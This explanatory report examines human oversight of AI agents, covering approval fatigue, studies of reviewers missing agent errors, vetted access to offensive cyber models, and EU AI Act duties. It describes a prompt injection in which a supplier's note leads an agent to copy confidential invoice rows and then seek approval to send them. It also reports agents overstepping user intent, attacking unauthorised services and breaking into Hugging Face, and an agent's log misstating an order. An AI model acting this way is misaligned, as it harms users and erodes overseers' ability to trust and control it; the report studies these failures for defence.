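Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have checked less carefully than someone protecting her own database. In flagged sessions from real use, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was also more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%), but people may use the two modes for different work.

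Independent evidence also suggests that frequent requests wear users down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the request what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

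Harness developers have tried several ways of asking users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan, permanently allows one type of action, or answers only when an action seems risky. Permanent permission saves the most effort, but it gradually lets the agent do more unchecked. The paper found risk-based screening only in research systems. Anthropic has since made the automated check, which is a version of this screening, the default for most Claude Code users.

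The automated check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still advises people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

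### When people write the rules themselves

People might also answer fewer requests if they settled some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

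Participants who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the seven excessive ones. Another group, which blocked only about 40%, first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked to review. Participants reported feeling in control whichever design they used.

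Some of these approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. But the study shows why a rule to ask the user shouldn't count as a limit, since it leaves the decision to someone who may be tired, while a "never" rule blocks the action however tired the user is.

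### Looking without finding

Researchers had evidence before agents were common that adding a person to an AI system doesn't automatically improve decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro and co-authors combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Newer experiments show in more detail how a person can check an agent's work and still miss an error.

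In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such cases with a usable result.

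In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers tracked how far participants got towards finding the hidden defects.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
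|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making a relevant one, so a log showing that a reviewer ran tests is weak evidence that she could have found the error. Her confidence is weak evidence too, since participants rated theirs four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect and gave a rating.

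Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. The tasks were short and their success rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often people would find defects in other software.

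A clearer display may save time without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Only 12 people took part in that test, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

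People in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure had been reasonable. In an earlier trial of the standard screen, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a restaurant order, and the participant believed this although the order contained two. A refund reviewer therefore needs to see the order record itself.

### Why detection falls

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control systems. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch a machine that nearly always works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People are poor at watching for long periods, and they lose the skill needed to step in because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice.

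Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is anchoring, which makes a reviewer more likely to agree with the agent's decision if she sees it before forming her own. Approval fatigue makes both worse. Reviewers also lose skill, which happens more slowly and is probably harder to reverse. A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but one who has stopped settling refunds herself needs practice to regain the skill.

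Some direct evidence suggests that attention fades after success. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when they had just seen the agent's code fail, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Providers train models partly on people's reactions, and tired reviewers approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. If a provider treats these approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour such plans, which make later reviewers less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

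The evidence for long-term effects is weaker than the evidence for fatigue, and nobody has yet followed a group of refund reviewers for two years. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on research about other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers using software agents, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu observe that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

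Loss of skill may also make it harder to keep an AI system switched off. For example, a shop that no longer employs refund staff can halt its agent in seconds, but requests then pile up until it switches the agent on again. Kim argues in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* that designers ask whether people can stop a system but rarely whether they can keep it stopped. Kim's studies concern emotional attachment to AI, so they support the point about skill only indirectly.

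### Limiting output to what people can review

*The Supervision Paradox* (2026) concludes from these problems that operators should restrict the AI instead of asking more of its reviewers. The argument has three premises. People remain legally responsible for what AI systems do. The amount that a person can check in a given time has a biological ceiling. Commercial pressure pushes AI output ever further above this ceiling. Human review then becomes a formality, with a person in place mainly to take the blame. Of the three, only output is open to change, so the preprint proposes

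$$V_{\text{eff}} = \min(V, C_{\max}),$$

where $V$ is the output the AI could produce, $C_{\max}$ the amount people can review, and $V_{\text{eff}}$ the output the operator allows.

This would mean a hard daily limit on how many cases one person may approve, a ban on approving several cases with one click, a forced delay before the approval button works, and a ceiling on AI's share of the work. The proposal covers only fields where errors do serious harm and no mechanical test can settle whether an answer is right, such as medicine and the courts. Its author, who runs a company that advises on AI governance, gives no empirical estimates of the ceiling or of how fast reviewers get worse.

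The refund shop falls outside that scope, but it illustrates when such a limit would help. If the agent handled only the 200 requests that employees can review, it would make two errors a day, and employees would miss an average of 0.6 of them. Employees would also have to settle the other 800 requests, and if they too got 1% wrong, they would add eight errors. The total would be 8.6, the same as without the limit. The limit therefore helps only if people make fewer errors than the agent, or if some of the decisions don't need to be made at all. The preprint replies that an AI's error rate in tests may not hold in difficult real cases, and that working with AI may raise people's error rate. Both are possible, but an operator would have to measure them before knowing whether a limit helps.

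### Can tools raise the ceiling?

The preprint also assumes that tools can't raise the ceiling much, because somebody has to check their output. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that could test this assumption. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

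The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, using four displays. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's restrictions. A log listing every earlier step in order cut this to 32.5%. The team's own display, which puts the restriction beside a statement of what the file was made from, cut it to 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them better was uncertain, and could plausibly be zero. The better displays took about twice as long to read as the conventional prompt.

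Suppose the shop has two hours a day for reviews. The last two columns apply the experiment's detection rates and median times to the shop's 1,000 requests and 10 errors. As before, triage flags 200 requests, which include 8 of the errors.

| Display | Wrong requests approved | Median time | Errors caught, random order | Errors caught, flagged requests first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 16.3 s | 2.0 | 3.9 |
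| Log in time order | 32.5% | 38.6 s | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Hossain's display | 24.2% | 33.2 s | 1.6 | 6.1 |

When requests come in random order, the preprint's assumption holds up well. People catch the most errors with the conventional prompt because they get through more than twice as many requests. With triage, careful reading is worth the time, and people using Hossain's display catch three times as many errors as they did with the conventional prompt in random order. Tools can therefore raise the limit on how many errors people catch if they also choose which requests people look at.

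Real detection rates would probably be lower. Half of the requests in the experiment were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, but only 4% of the shop's flagged requests would be wrong. Somebody must also check the triage, as the preprint points out. The shop can do this by reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests, and a sample of a given size is about as informative for 100,000 requests as for 1,000. Keeping up with the flagged requests is harder, because the same triage would flag 20,000 of 100,000 requests a day. Triage therefore raises the limit on how many requests the shop can handle, but doesn't remove it.

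### Looking after the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and operators to share the work of keeping reviewers alert. Developers can prevent anchoring by making the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the agent's. They can also ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions for review. This grouping is compatible with the preprint's ban on approving cases in batches. It may help the reviewer spot a fraud by showing her related refunds side by side, whereas the ban stops her from accepting a batch of unrelated refunds with one click, which would reveal nothing.

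Operators can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also drop targets for the number of cases approved and prevent people from reviewing outputs they would benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues assembled these measures from research on automation and human-computer interaction, but did not test them on people supervising agents.

Planted errors, which they call canaries, look especially useful because they replace the assumed 70% with a measurement. If the shop slips five false requests a day into the queue and blocks their payment, it will have 100 results after 20 working days. If reviewers catch 70 of the false requests, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. The shop could also see whether the rate drops late in a shift. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance,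 and that managers may use the data to judge employees' performance.

Feedback may help too. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and understood the results better. Some of the gain may come from practice, but it suggests that reviewers can improve when they learn what they missed. In ordinary work they rarely find out, because a missed error usually stays hidden.

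Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to authorise each step. They partly accept that better tools will help, but argue that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

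### Where a reviewer is worth the cost

People sometimes stop serious harm. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, a human reviewer refused an AI agent's harmful proposed change to public software. However, AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Reviewers can also refuse an action for a reason that nobody thought to write into a rule, so they are most valuable where a single mistake would be serious or irreversible.

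Reviewing an action is worthwhile when it saves more than it costs. If an action is wrong with probability $e$, a reviewer recognises the error with probability $d$, and the error would cost $H$, a review saves $e \times d \times H$ on average. Suppose a review takes half a minute of an employee's time at £18 an hour, so that it costs 15p. For a £30 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 70% of errors saves 21p, slightly more than the review costs, while an inattentive one who catches 13.6% saves 4p. For a £200 refund with the same chance of being wrong, the careful reviewer saves £1.40 and the inattentive one saves 27p, so both save more than the review costs.

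These sums leave out the valid refunds that a reviewer wrongly refuses. Hossain's participants refused 14% of legitimate requests when they saw the most detailed display, and 8% when they saw the conventional prompt. At 14%, a reviewer checking 200 random requests would turn away about 28 honest customers while stopping one or two wrong payments. The experiment's suspicious setting probably inflates that figure, but the shop should still let a reviewer ask the customer for more evidence instead of refusing.

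The shop could combine approval with its £50 cap. The agent would settle smaller refunds alone, subject to audit, and an employee would approve the larger ones that the agent currently has to turn away. About a fifth of valid claims are above the cap, so 1,000 requests a day would lead to roughly 200 reviews, which is all the employees have time for.

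## Restricting who may use a system and for what

An operator can reduce the number of difficult requests that reach the agent by restricting who may use the system and for what purpose. Reviewers then have less to catch.

### How a restriction changes the odds

Each kind of request $r$ has its own chance of an acceptable result, and the overall probability is the average over the requests the agent receives:

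$$P(B \in A \mid C) = \sum_r P(r \mid C)\,P(B \in A \mid r).$$

A restriction changes the first factor, the share of each kind of request, but not the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund agent's 10 daily errors fall unevenly across three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Requests a day | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in customer with a recent order | 950 | 4 |
| No account or no matching order | 40 | 3 |
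| Attempted fraud | 10 | 3 |

If the shop admits only logged-in customers with a recent order, it turns away 5% of requests and avoids 60% of the errors, so the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Most of the 40 customers without a matching order are probably honest (some received the coat as a present), and an employee has to deal with them. Fraudsters will also adapt. If half of them buy something and log in, the error rate rises to about 0.6%.

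A provider can use the same idea to decide which requests its model should answer. Vetting separates out a group in which a smaller share of people mean harm, whereas better training couldn't change that share in the phishing argument.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for an exploit (working code that uses a software flaw to break in), and 100 of them are criminals. If an exploit is worth $100 to an honest tester and the average misuse costs $50,000, answering does more good than harm only when fewer than about one in 500 people mean harm. Here one in 100 does, so the provider should refuse everyone. Suppose an identity check then admits 8,000 of the honest testers and five of the criminals. Only about one approved person in 1,600 means harm, so the model should answer this group. The other 1,900 honest testers are still refused. If the average misuse cost $1 million, even the approved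 group would be too risky.

### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all give vetted security professionals access to capabilities that they withhold from the public. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber. The earlier programme began in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

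OpenAI requires an organisation that applies to describe its intended use, and the person applying to show a government identity document. The terms on the application form allow only defensive, authorised work. Customers may not share their login details and are responsible for everything anyone does with them. If a breach of the terms leads to a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover it, and the limit on liability in the ordinary contract doesn't apply. OpenAI concedes on the same form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

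The terms for government work limit the purpose more tightly. A contractor may use this access to protect the government systems it was approved for, but not to protect its own offices or develop a product. This limit binds the contractor but not the model, which would do the same work on the contractor's own network. OpenAI therefore has to detect a breach through monitoring or hear about it from someone.

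OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in, and gives approved users the general model without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to test them, and it includes models that OpenAI trained separately.

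OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with the example of a published flaw in a widely used web framework. When a user asks for an exploit, the public version of GPT-5.5 declines, while the version for approved users writes one, along with a practice server to try it on. The version for approved users declines to run the exploit against a live website, but the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, builds the attack.

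In August OpenAI measured how often its newer models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's training still made it refuse. Blue users gain more on ordinary defensive work, which this test didn't cover. Only the Blue level is a purely human-side constraint, because at the Red level OpenAI also changes the weights, which makes the model more willing to help with attacks. The access check there has to make up for the refusals this change removed.

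OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, along with account security and legal declarations. It may limit the more permissive models where it can't see how they're used, for example when a customer has arranged for it to store no data or reaches the model through another company's platform. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key.

The published results are mostly about the flaws the models found. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to discover two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed the problem. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that the next model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Researchers also used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system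 on many servers.

These figures are good evidence of what defenders gain from access, but they don't show how often approved users misuse it. OpenAI's announcements in May and August don't include the number of rejected applicants or suspended accounts, so an outsider can't tell whether one in 1,600 approved users is a criminal or one in 100.

### Mistakes, stolen accounts and excluded defenders

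Knowing who the user is doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no identity check would have helped prevent it.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that gives the model a difficult assignment surrounded by easily hacked services it must leave alone. GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it added safety instructions. Approved customers had been able to use the older model since August, but vetting them did not lower its rate of these attacks.

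Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts, because they can use them to make requests that wouldn't work from an ordinary account. Security keys make theft harder, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts requests sent by software only from networks that OpenAI has approved. Neither measure stops an approved employee from selling what the model finds.

Stricter checks also exclude more honest people. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. Anthropic began with a much smaller group than OpenAI. In April it was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

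In October, Anthropic replaced that arrangement with three levels of access, all of which include the newer Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's public models still block most security work. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individuals can apply for the defensive level, but only organisations can apply for the level that covers simulated attacks. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data.

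O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that the independent volunteers who maintain open-source software also lose out. Large companies depend on their code, but the volunteers, unlike those companies, lack the resources for the compliance work that approval involves. Instead of access, they may get a flood of reports from other people's automated tools.

A provider can help such people without giving them the model. Anthropic (2026) now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, so maintainers get the findings and Anthropic keeps control of the models. That seems a sensible compromise for finding flaws, though somebody still has to check each finding and write the fix.

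### Moonshot's cuts to its training data

The Chinese company Moonshot couldn't vet the users of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro because it was releasing the model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

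| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. An attacker who wants a more capable model can download DeepSeek's. Moonshot's decision therefore adds little safety at present, although it would add more if every developer of open models did the same.

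A criminal may get past OpenAI's check by lying on the application form, but lying to Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. However, Moonshot's cuts apply to everyone, including a hospital's security team with every right to test its own systems. OpenAI can close an account when it discovers a mistake, but Moonshot can't recall a downloaded model, and someone with enough money could train the missing skills back in.

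### How long a restriction lasts

Access programmes cover only models that a provider runs itself, so a rejected applicant can turn to an open model once one has the same ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

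*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security lab Irregular, gives a sense of how quickly models are improving at cyberattacks. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result scored zero on Irregular's test of long attacks. By the time of this assessment, Kimi K3 could recover from failed approaches and keep track of an attack over a long session more consistently than the open models Irregular had tested earlier. However, it didn't achieve a confirmed break-in in Irregular's vulnerability-research runs.

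In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify governments in stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach nonproliferation, the term for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and argue that it suits AI badly. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known and there is no comparable material for inspectors to control.

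To contain a dangerous capability, a government would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open weights, then on paid access to capable models, and would probably end up licensing each release. Much of the burden would fall on companies and users who had harmed nobody. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider the approach brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a technical advance made training much cheaper, the protection would fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on it would not have built other defences.

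Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. When the first computer worms spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and got better at distributing fixes, and nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws, far faster than a person can, have been freely available for years. They came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which also work when the attacker hasn't used AI.

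They admit that the earlier transition was painful, with teenagers bringing down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They mainly oppose government control over what companies may release, so they object much less to a voluntary programme like Daybreak than to a licensing law.

The best reply is that restrictions give defenders time to prepare, even though they eventually stop working. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. For example, if open models could find the same 588 new Linux flaws in four to seven months, the maintainers would have to fix between 84 and 147 a month to finish first. They would have had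 no head start if everyone had received GPT-6 Cyber on the same day.

The history of automated tools also supports openness less than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Many of those tools find an input that crashes a program, and an attacker needs considerable skill to turn the crash into a break-in. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote the working exploits, which removes some of the difficulty that used to hold back amateurs. Free access may therefore favour defenders less than it did.

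But a head start helps only if defenders can act on it. Anthropic wrote in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced risk enough. A hospital with no security staff gains little from a five-month delay, whoever has the model in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan seem right that restriction can't be the main defence, and OpenAI's argument supports using it as a temporary one while somebody pays to fix the vulnerabilities.

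### Licences for a particular use

As well as vetting users, a regulator could license each deployment, meaning the use of one system in one setting. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a standard for this, modelled on the certificates aircraft need before they may fly. Saparning, an AI systems engineer, argues that existing audits and risk frameworks describe a system but don't determine whether it may run in, for example, a particular hospital.

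The assessor would examine the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of shutting it down and its intended use. The deployment would then receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In high-risk settings every score has to reach a threshold set for that country and field:

$$\min(R, A, E, C, T) \ge \tau.$$

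Here $C$ is the control score, $T$ is the auditability score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The rule makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk.

Suppose the refund agent scores 85, 78, 90, 55 and 88, and the threshold is 70. The average is 79, but the agent fails because its control score is only 55. Where people's safety is at stake, the low end of each score's margin of error must also meet the threshold, so a score of 74 give or take 6 would fail. The regulator could also approve a system with conditions, such as a human veto over certain actions.

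An approved system would get a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, tied to a fixed record of the evidence. Insurers and customers could check the certificate automatically, and the regulator could withdraw it after a serious incident or a change in the system. In terms of predictability, the certificate would record the conditions $C$ under which the system's behaviour had been tested, and would stop the operator from moving the system into different conditions without anyone noticing.

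The proposal's arithmetic is simple, but nobody has a reliable way to produce the scores it needs, such as an alignment score of 78. Even the Princeton team's narrower measures of consistency are still changing. A precise threshold applied to rough scores could give operators false confidence. The requirements that an assessor can check directly, such as having logs and a working emergency brake, look more useful for now.

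### Preparing the people who use it

Operators can also restrict access to people who have had suitable training. A general version of this became a legal duty in the EU in February 2025. Article 4 of the AI Act, as it then stood, required providers and deployers (the Act's word for operators) to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". The level required depended on people's experience and on where they would use the system.

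In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a less strict rule, under which the Commission and national governments would encourage companies to train their staff. The EU has since amended the Act, so guides that describe the original duty may be out of date. Neither the original wording nor the Commission's proposal prescribed a course or an exam.

A general course on AI may not improve supervision much. In the experiment on hidden defects, programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, and practice with feedback seemed to help.

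For the refund shop, this suggests teaching reviewers about orders, couriers and common frauds, then testing them on planted false requests. The shop could let only employees who catch enough of the false requests approve refunds above £50. The test would measure how well they review requests, which a certificate of attendance can't show.

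## Legal duties and liability for those who deploy AI

The law sometimes requires precautions that operators can also take voluntarily, such as testing their reviewers and installing an emergency brake. An operator that neglects a regulatory duty can be fined even if nobody is harmed, but it owes compensation only after damage occurs. Contracts can shift some of these duties and costs between the provider and the operator.

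### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's most detailed duties apply to systems it calls high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, border control and credit scoring. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, in which AI may serve as a safety component. Neither annex covers refunds, so the shop's refund agent falls outside these duties. If the shop also had the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

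The Act's definition of "provider" covers more than the companies that train models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, it includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A shop that buys access to a model and builds its own instalment agent around it is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that agent.

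Article 14 covers design. In the text on the European Commission's website, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the provider must make a high-risk system that people can oversee effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
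- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the operator to carry out. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person notices 70% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair miss 9%, compared with 30% for one person alone. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both are looking at the same blurred photograph.

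Article 26 covers use. This table applies the main duties in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* to the instalment agent.

| Duty of the operator | What the shop might do |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Run the agent only for the countries and loan sizes that the instructions cover |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Appoint a credit officer who may overrule the agent and has time to do so |
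| Use relevant and representative data, where it controls the data | Replace income records that are five years old |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report the risk if normal use may be dangerous | Switch the agent off and tell the provider and the regulator if it rejects nearly everyone over 60 |
| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Save the record of each decision |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | Put a notice on the application page |

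An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*.

The first duty in the table may matter most for predictability. A provider can estimate how a system behaves only under the conditions it has tested, and it states those conditions in the instructions for use. An operator that stays within them can rely on the provider's evidence.

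The duty to appoint an overseer is vaguer. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who this person is or how a company should meet or enforce the requirement. This is partly deliberate, because Article 26 preserves the operator's freedom to organise its own staff, and one staffing rule would hardly suit both a hospital and a bank. But although the Act describes the overseer's qualifications, it does not specify how many errors she has to catch.

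### When an operator becomes a provider

An operator can take on the provider's much longer list of duties without training anything. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case would cover a shop that bought a finished customer-service agent and began using it to approve instalments. The shop might leave the weights unchanged, but it would change the conditions of use, $C$. Earlier tests may provide little information about the agent's behaviour under the new conditions, so it makes sense to require the company that changed them to test again.

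The new provider needs information that only the original provider has. The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the product's terms could therefore leave the shop with all the duties but without the information it needs to meet them. The exemption is fair to a supplier that never intended its chatbot to assess borrowers, but if most suppliers add the sentence as a routine precaution, the right to information will rarely apply.

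A company that builds a high-risk system from other companies' parts has a firmer claim on its suppliers. It must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service, setting out the information and access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The instalment agent might combine one company's model, another's harness and a consultant's instructions. If it starts rejecting good customers after a model update, the shop has to find out which of the three caused the problem, and the agreements determine whom it can ask.

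### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Operators have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU signed an amending law on 8 July 2026 and that it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 14, 25 and 26.

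| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14, 25 and 26 for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The shop therefore has until December 2027 to prepare its instalment agent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready in time. It also softens the duty to train staff, now requiring only "measures to support" their AI literacy. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a company whose system talks to the public must still make sure people know they are dealing with AI, despite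 the delay. That duty applies to the refund agent too.

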